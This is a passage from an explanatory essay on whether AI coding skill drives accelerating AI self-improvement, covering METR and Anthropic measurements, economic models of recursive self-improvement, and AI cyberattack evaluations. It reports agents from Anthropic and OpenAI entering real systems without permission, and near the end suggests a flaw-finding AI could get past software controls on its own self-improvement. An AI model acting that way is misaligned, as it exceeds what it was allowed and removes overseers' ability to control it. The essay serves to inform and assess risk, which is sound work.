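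In this task, Claude also avoids the problem of recognising an improvement, which Karnofsky thought was so hard. Correctness checks and a stopwatch show whether each round produced an improvement, as they would for a faster way of sorting lists.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers a wider range of software tasks. It hires programmers to do each task and records how long they take. One task is to speed up a tool for testing trading methods by writing custom code for graphics processors. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this takes a human programmer about eight hours. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human rather than the model.

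Anthropic, citing these measurements, gives a horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR gave Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, but warns that measurements above that length are unreliable with its current tasks. METR can therefore now learn little from the test about the strongest models except that they have reached its upper limit.

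The earlier figures were rough as well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first estimate for that model as 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an upper limit of over 20 hours that METR thought was probably noise from a lack of data. The horizon for Opus 4.5 falls to 27 minutes if the model must succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of half. Somebody who gave it ten tasks of about half an hour each would have to redo about two of them, compared with about five if each task took nearly five hours.

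A long time horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system programs better than its developers. A competent person given a 16-hour task and enough time will usually finish it, whereas a model with a 16-hour horizon fails at half of such tasks. The people METR hires also didn't build the model, and someone who has worked on a codebase for years may need much less time to change it than a newcomer. A long horizon does mean that a company can now hand over long pieces of work with a fair chance of success. If attempts are cheap and failures are easy to spot, that may be enough to make the machine the better choice.

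Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is a much bigger job than any of these. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, ported 535,496 lines in 11 days under one engineer. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, more than one person could read carefully. But a port starts with a finished program that shows what the new version has to do, and the agents can run both versions and compare the results. People had already made most of the decisions about what Bun should be. The port is impressive evidence that AI agents can code to a given design, but it shows little about how well they can produce one.

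Claude has also found faults that its developers missed. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When the company tested it on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's public website for Claude, before they reached users. This supports the idea, raised in reply to rwallace's 2009 argument, that a tireless program might find faults in the work of programmers more intelligent than itself. However, the test doesn't compare Claude and people fairly, because it includes only bugs that people missed.

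A set task can involve inventing methods as well as writing code. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The task was to close the gap between how well the weak model does alone and how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent by proposing ideas, testing them and sharing what they found.

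The agents spent 800 hours on this in total, about ten times what two people work in an ordinary week, but used only about $18,000 of computing power. Their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

These results are strong evidence that AI beats skilled people at some set tasks in AI development. It is much less certain that AI beats them at most such tasks. Anthropic ran the training-code test, the bug review and the supervision experiment on its own models, and it chose which results to publish.

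### Doing the whole job better

Most of a developer's job is not a set task with a score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a list by the research organisation Epoch AI of the kinds of work involved in AI research: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and software, building code and datasets, running the training, analysing results and communicating findings. The paper reports that OpenAI's researchers used agents more for every kind of work in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents produced.

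Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research Claude does, using a scale that Epoch AI helped develop. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4 it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Anthropic describes AL4 as Claude "leading" the work. In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

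So Claude still needed close direction for roughly two-thirds of the work. Even when it led, someone chose the task, wrote the prompt and supervised. The 26 per cent therefore does not measure how much of the work Claude does better than the staff, or how much it could do without them.

The number is also uncertain because Anthropic's own models did the rating, using Slack messages and other internal records. The distinction between close direction and a high-level prompt is not sharp, so a slightly lenient rater could put a lot of work in the wrong category. If the true share were 15 per cent, wrongly promoting one in seven of the AL3 tasks would raise the measured share to 26 per cent. Such an error is less likely to explain the whole rise since February if Anthropic used the same method both times.

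OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is limited to set tasks, and the word "intern" implies that the system does not yet match OpenAI's staff. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

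OpenAI's agents also often needed help with the tasks they completed. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An intervention could be anything from a small hint to a complete change of approach, so this doesn't show how much the agents contributed. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear.

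The company also reports that its research staff use 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent's hours count the same whether it makes a discovery or spends all night on a bad idea.

Much depends on judgement, which Anthropic has tested using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction before correcting course. It showed several versions of Claude the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the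 time.

These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On another 127 occasions, when the researcher's move was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If every decision were of one kind or the other, these rates held for all of them, and researchers chose badly two-thirds of the time, Mythos Preview would still make the better choice in only about 49 per cent of cases. People who build leading AI systems are unlikely to choose badly that often, so their judgement was probably still better overall. The judge also knew how the researcher's step had turned out but had to guess how Claude's would have, since nobody had tried it. This probably helped Claude in the first set and hurt it in the second.

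Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on something closer to a full research project. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The team repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

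The agents could write the code, but their research still wasn't good enough, as Karnofsky's objection would predict. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and researchers may be hard to please when somebody else answers their question differently. The contrast with Anthropic's supervision experiment is also informative, because the agents there had a score to raise, while these had to satisfy experts who knew the subject.

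Anthropic's staff describe much larger effects on their own work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, staff who used its most capable internal model put the average gain at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

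METR considered these answers very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and an individual's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised another staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Even if the factor of 12 were right, it would compare people who have AI with people who don't, and a tool that made its users 12 times as productive could still be useless without them.

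The latest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after 11 weeks of work with access to internal data and interviews with staff. It mainly covers the pace of progress but also describes who does the work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), people at the company told METR that research advances mainly with the help of AI and not through fully autonomous AI contributions, although there were signs that these would soon play a larger role.

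Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic might have commercial reasons to exaggerate what Claude can do, so its co-founder's agreement is some evidence for the finding.

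However, outsiders cannot check the finding. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but he argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up the research would show other companies how to go faster too.

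## Whether better programming makes AI progress accelerate

An AI that writes good code for its developers should help them finish its successor sooner. This leads to an intelligence explosion only if each system helps more than the last, and by enough to make up for the remaining improvements being harder to find.

### How long the next doubling takes

Suppose an AI's ability doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before. If k is 1, ability doubles every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If k is 1.2, the next two doublings take 14.4 and 17.3 months, and progress gradually slows. If k is 0.7, they take 8.4 and 5.9 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months in total, so in this model ability passes every finite level within that time.

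No real system could double infinitely often, because k would rise as the system approached some physical limit. But that limit might be far away. Ten doublings would make a system about a thousand times as capable. They would take 39 months if k is 0.7, ten years if k is 1, and about 26 years if k is 1.2.

Smaller differences are hard to see at first. If k is 0.95, the second doubling takes 11.4 months, and if k is 1.05, it takes 12.6. Nobody measures AI ability precisely enough to tell these apart after two years, yet progress ends in an explosion after 20 years if k is 0.95 and slows down forever if k is 1.05.

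Progress can also speed up a great deal without exploding. If developers get a tool that makes them twice as fast, a doubling that used to take 12 months takes 6. If the tool never improves and ideas get no harder to find, later doublings also take 6 months, so k is 0.5 for the first doubling with the tool and 1 for every later one.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treated acceleration as a question of returns on investment. A system can use its thinking to build bigger, faster or better-designed minds, which then do more thinking. Acceleration depends on how much thinking the system gets in return. He suggested that each side in the debate write down the curve of returns it believed in, so that people could check the curves against history.

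Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) do something like this for AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure progress mainly by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. By their figures, better algorithms cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, halving it about every nine months.

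Whether AI progress accelerates depends on two effects. The first is that past progress changes how hard the next improvement is to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more research. The second is that more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find improvements. Cunningham and colleagues express each effect as the percentage change in researchers' monthly efficiency gains when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If the two effects add up to more than 1 per cent, progress accelerates even with the same people and computers, and if they add up to less, it fizzles out.

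This total, E, determines k by the formula k = 2^(1 − E). Suppose the first effect contributes 0.4 and help from AI contributes 0.3. The total is 0.7, so each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. If AI becomes more useful in research and contributes 0.9, while ideas stay just as hard to find, the total is 1.3 and each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last. At a total of 0.7, a machine able to design better machines would not lead to an intelligence explosion, although Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

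*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a similar model, in which a "reproduction number" compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. As with Yudkowsky's criticality, the threshold is 1. The paper points out that a system need not cross it at any particular level of ability. The crossing can also happen before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid without it. This makes a skill a poor marker of the point where improvement becomes self-sustaining. An AI could become a better programmer than its builders while the reproduction number was still 0.7, or long after it had passed 1.

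### The work that faster coding leaves

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent coding, and an AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The project now takes 60 + 4 = 64 days, making it 1.56 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 60 days, so it could never be more than 1.67 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer.

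The calculation assumes that the other 60 days of work stay the same. If the AI also did half of that work ten times as fast, for example by analysing results, the project would take 37 days and go 2.7 times as fast. But researchers might need extra days to check code that they didn't write.

The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same kind of project. When code is easier to produce, they can choose projects that need a lot of it, which they would previously have ruled out, and they might gain more than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. A researcher who writes code while waiting for an experiment to finish may save no days by writing it faster.

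Studies of software developers suggest that coding activity can grow faster than the output of finished software. In a study of 802 developers, published in July 2026, He and colleagues reported that pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, ran at 2.09 times their baseline. This measures activity, and a developer can double the count without doing more work by splitting one large change into two. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) also measured software releases, and found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent.

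These last two figures roughly match what Amdahl's law would predict if coding made up 36 per cent of the work behind a release. The match is only suggestive, because 180 per cent is the top of a range, and writing more code is not the same as writing the same code faster. Releasing ordinary software also differs from discovering something about how to train AI. But anyone who saw only the pull requests would have expected a much larger effect on finished products.

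A similar limit applies to the AI being built. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and no further improvement can bring it below 50. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. Code that already gets half the possible work out of a chip can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI works through the parts it is good at and then stalls on the rest.

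The economists expect the biggest gains where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model cheaper to run, and smaller gains in designing new architectures, where checking is expensive. Karnofsky argued in 2011 that a machine would struggle to recognise improvements to itself. In the economists' account, this difficulty doesn't stop self-improvement, but it determines which parts of the work improve and how soon those parts become a minor share of the problem.

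### Whether experiments need more computers

The most disputed bottleneck is the computing power researchers use to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on the final training of its models and 90 per cent on experiments. If a laboratory adds a thousand AI researchers but no chips, each will have very little computing power for experiments.

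How much this matters depends on how many experiments are wasted. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and ten of them succeed. Better researchers could choose better experiments, which might raise the number of successes to at most 100 with the same chips. Better programmers might also run more experiments on each chip, until they reached a limit there too.

In 2025 several researchers tried to determine whether limited computing power would keep AI progress from accelerating. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that better software alone could plausibly cause an intelligence explosion, even with a fixed stock of chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far staff can replace computing power by looking at how AI companies responded when the relative price of the two changed. Their results were inconclusive, according to the later paper by Cunningham and colleagues,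 which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote.

Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models, and this is a large part of the difficulty. If a training method that works on a small model also works on a large one, researchers can divide their chips among many small tests. If its benefit appears only at full size, every test needs more chips as the models grow. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found some support for the second possibility. They estimated that algorithms for the first stage of training improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. A laboratory that could run only small tests might therefore miss much of the progress, and an AI that invented excellent methods might have to wait for enough chips to use them.

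A company could test this more directly by randomly varying the number of staff and chips it gives its research teams and comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment but recognise that it would be expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The managers would be guessing, but they spend real budgets on both researchers and computing power.

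METR looked for bottlenecks during its 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power, including computing power for experiments, would seriously hold up progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and Infobae reports that it had no confidence in the conclusion. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

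Even if METR is right, its conclusion applies to a period when the supply of chips keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips more than triples every year. A company that can buy more chips each year may never reach the limit that a fixed stock would impose.

More capable AI also earns revenue, which helps to buy those chips, and the added computing power produces more capable AI. This loop could keep progress accelerating when software alone could not, but it is slower because it depends on building factories and power stations and raising money from investors. It resembles the growth that Hanson described, and it gives other people a chance to interfere. In the first three months of 2026, for example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

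### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI progress was already sustaining its own acceleration. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Claude Opus 4.7.

In the data they used, research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been tripling every year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For one tripling to lead to the next without outside help, those seven points have to make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15 per cent more productive for each point.

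They then estimated how much each point actually sped up engineers. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the best Claude model of that month. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff claimed with Mythos Preview, spread over those 16 points, is 9 per cent a point, compounded. They concluded that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

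There are good reasons to think that 9 per cent is too high, since the staff probably overestimated their gains and their labour is only one input to research, alongside the computing power for experiments. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the condition depends on the value of the latest point. If each of the first ten points had added 2 per cent and each of the last six had added 22 per cent, the total would still be a factor of four, but the current value would be well above the line while the average was below it. The paper accepts that the value of a point is probably rising.

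The estimate also depends heavily on what the staff say. The factor of 12 they claimed by October works out to about 17 per cent a point if spread over 16 points, and about 10 per cent if spread over 25. The conclusion could therefore easily be reversed, though this evidence is too weak to show that the line has been crossed. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham themselves call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid, prolonged acceleration.

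More direct evidence that easy gains run out comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1 per cent took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. Most of that time went on ideas that failed.

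METR then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 and the March 2026 code, which people had already improved 78 times. The models made only small contributions. By the same estimate, human experts would have made the training about 4 per cent faster for that money. Claude achieved its 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's own test on code that had much more room for improvement.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples on the low branches and leaves the rest to people. A robot with a longer reach brings in another burst of apples. Similarly, each new model could speed up research for a while, even if every burst soon ended. Whether the bursts get bigger depends on whether the robots' reach grows faster than the apples thin out, which is again the question about k.

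### How much faster Anthropic is going

The strongest claim that AI is already speeding up its own development came from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He saw this as a reason for the whole industry to slow down. He had access to Anthropic's internal data, but the essay's opening argument gives no figure for the speedup.

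Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in the same month that no intelligence explosion was imminent. Noah Smith published the piece on his blog, Noahpinion, and lists its main arguments in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* Naam wrote that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research. He expected each gain in ability to speed up research by less than the one before, and thought that faster progress would take exponentially more chips and money. He also saw no sign that progress had accelerated.

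Anthropic was more cautious in its reports than its chief executive, Amodei. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August risk report that its models had not yet compressed two years of progress into one, the point at which it plans to have stronger safeguards in place. In September it still found no sustained doubling of pace due to AI. This doesn't contradict Amodei, though. thezvi reports that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published that month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which is large but short of a doubling.

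In its assessment of 5 November, METR gave a higher figure, estimating that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express quotes METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had recently estimated 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

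So Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration now looks wrong, at least for Anthropic. He could hardly have known, since the clearest evidence came from models the public had never seen. thezvi notes that, from the released models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change. The acceleration also surprised people who follow the subject closely, such as Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

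The size of the change is still uncertain. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other tasks. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20 per cent higher than the rate METR used, a speed-up of 1.9 times would fall to about 1.6. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team about the findings. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but they give it free use of their models.

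The cause of the acceleration is even harder to establish than its size. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its computing power for training faster. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours, METR thought that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted.

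However, the scores began to rise faster in October 2025, and as late as February 2026 Claude was leading less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On its account, then, AI became the main cause at about the time the other causes were weakening, and the pace stayed high throughout. This is possible, since Claude could help a great deal without leading the work. But it is a convenient coincidence, and outsiders cannot check it because of the redactions.

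If the estimate is right, better coding is probably not the whole explanation. The part of a doubling attributed to AI would make research about 1.8 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, coding could account for all of that only if it used to take up at least 44 per cent of the work, and at exactly 44 per cent the AI would have to do it instantly. If coding took up less, AI must also have been helping with other work, such as choosing or analysing experiments.

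METR's finding does not refute two of Naam's arguments. A doubled pace is compatible with diminishing returns, because it may be a single step that does not shorten later doublings. The pace also doubled while the company was using more and more computing power. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

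Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, expects the easy gains to last longer than this suggests. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving, by his account, one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. He thinks both fields have many results that nobody has been persistent enough to find. He may well be right about the parts of AI research that a quick test can score. His argument is less convincing for training methods that show their value only in a very large model, because an AI can check a proof repeatedly with little computing power, but each failed training run takes a lot.

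The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that this sort of progress leads to general intelligence at all. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, he argued in June 2026 that Anthropic had shown only faster coding under human control, and that AGI would take new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this possibility. In one version of their model, AI keeps getting better at making algorithms efficient, while the broader abilities that matter to the economy improve no faster than before. METR measured well-defined tasks, so its results can't rule this out. But they offer little reassurance either, because training a more capable AI consists partly of well-defined tasks, and an AI good only at those could still find a method that gave its successors broader abilities.

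METR concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration, because it had found no strong diminishing returns and no obvious bottleneck. A second doubling of pace would be much better evidence of an approaching explosion than the first, especially if it came without a large increase in staff and chips. At the new pace, Anthropic would produce the data to test this in about half the time it would have taken before.

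## Danger from coding skill without self-improvement

Most people in the early debate thought coding skill was dangerous because a system could use it to rewrite itself. But a system can also use that skill on other people's software. Anyone who is good at reading and debugging code is good at finding faults that its programmers missed, and some of those faults let an attacker steal data or take control of a computer.

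Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their invoices by number. The program checks that the customer has logged in, but not that the invoice is theirs. A programmer who notices the missing check can add it with one line of code. A thief needs the same understanding of the program to notice it, and can then read everyone's invoices by trying one number after another.

To break into a network, an AI system only has to outdo the people who wrote and maintain the network's software, and a small firm may have nobody working on security. So the system could become dangerous in this way while still a worse programmer than its builders. Karnofsky had argued in 2011 that powerful uses of AI could come before self-improvement, but he was thinking of weapons and medicine rather than break-ins.

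### Finding flaws and using them

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of hacking skill that seems to have come from coding skill. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the company did not explicitly train the model to attack software. They attribute its ability to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy", and say the same improvements made it better at repairing flaws. Outsiders cannot check this account, and the model's training data presumably included a lot of writing about security.

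An *exploit* is a working way to use a flaw. Exploiting the flaw in the invoice example takes no skill, but a flaw in a web browser may at first only make the browser crash, and turning that crash into control of the computer can be much harder than finding the flaw. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The newer Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning.

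Karnofsky thought the difficulty of recognising an improvement would hold back self-improving systems. Hacking mostly avoids this problem, because it is easy to check whether a program crashed or an attacker got in. An AI can therefore make thousands of attempts and keep whatever works. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The model found dozens of faults, including one that people had missed for 27 years. Easy, reliable checks are a good reason to expect AI to become good at hacking before it becomes good at redesigning itself.

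An independent review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined results from about fifteen tests, which mostly measure skill at writing exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered defenders up to $100 million of free use, so defenders may simply have searched harder.

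In curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Finding flaws is the part of hacking closest to debugging, and AI was probably good at it before Mythos Preview. In 2026, models improved more clearly at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

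### The 32-step network attack

A real attack usually requires many steps in the right order. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can complete a whole attack. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

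In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time by chance. But the newer version probably was better, since it also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

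A small gain in reliability can make a large difference to a long attack. If every step were equally likely to succeed and one failure ended the attempt, a model that finished 3 times in 10 would be succeeding at about 96 per cent of steps, and one that finished 6 times in 10 would be succeeding at a little over 98 per cent. In real attempts, a model can go back and try something else after a failure, but the arithmetic helps explain how a model that never finishes can be followed quite soon by one that often does.

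AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because nobody was defending the simulated one and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts that would have brought in a real security team.

Other conditions made the models look weaker. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its simulated attacks, found that each tenfold increase in computing budget improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails under AISI's budget might therefore succeed for an attacker who spends more on computing.

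### OpenAI's "Critical" level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that internal tests of its unreleased model Astra showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. The company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which it had not assigned to any earlier model. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

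OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines a model as Critical if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important real systems and write working exploits for them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. The level below, High, includes models that give people meaningful help with a complex break-in. The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release the model.

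Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploit writing. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI was judging its own model against its own definition, but AISI later provided an outside check. On 1 December, AISI published results from "Zero Energy", a better-protected simulated network that it had spent five months building, with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.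 AISI gave the models only the objective. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The result fits the second part of OpenAI's definition, although the test was again easier than a real attack in important ways. AISI disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of the network's Windows protections, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network had automatic protection but no security team. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as a description of the models' skill, since a larger budget or human help could improve the results, but the models might do worse against a company whose staff were watching.

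Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test also had no security team defending the network, but that limitation is much less reassuring for organisations that don't have one either.

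### A danger that comes before self-improvement

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had entered real systems without permission. The danger therefore extends beyond simulations, and it can arise without a malicious user or an intelligence explosion.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, illustrates the difference between the two routes to danger. By AISI's and Anthropic's assessments, it had reached a dangerous level of skill at cyberattacks while still well short of the point where AI development no longer needs people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports AISI's finding that an early version finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. AISI judged that it could attack small networks with weak security once it had access. Anthropic thought Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers.

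So the people who treated strong coding ability as a sign of danger were right, but these results do not support the reason they first gave. Good and Yudkowsky feared machines that would far exceed human intelligence. A break-in can do serious harm without leading to such machines, and people can often repair the damage and fix the flaw that let the attacker in.

Defenders can use the same skill. Carlini and colleagues expect them to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they did from earlier automated software-testing tools, but think attackers could have the advantage at first. When they wrote, software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. How dangerous the model is depends partly on how quickly people can repair the rest, and that speed has nothing to do with how well the model programs compared with its builders.

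A system that is very good at finding software flaws might also get past controls on self-improvement, such as Yudkowsky's improvements counter, because those controls are themselves software. This would not make the system any better at designing a successor, but it could remove one of the things stopping it from trying.

### Whether hacking can be separated from programming

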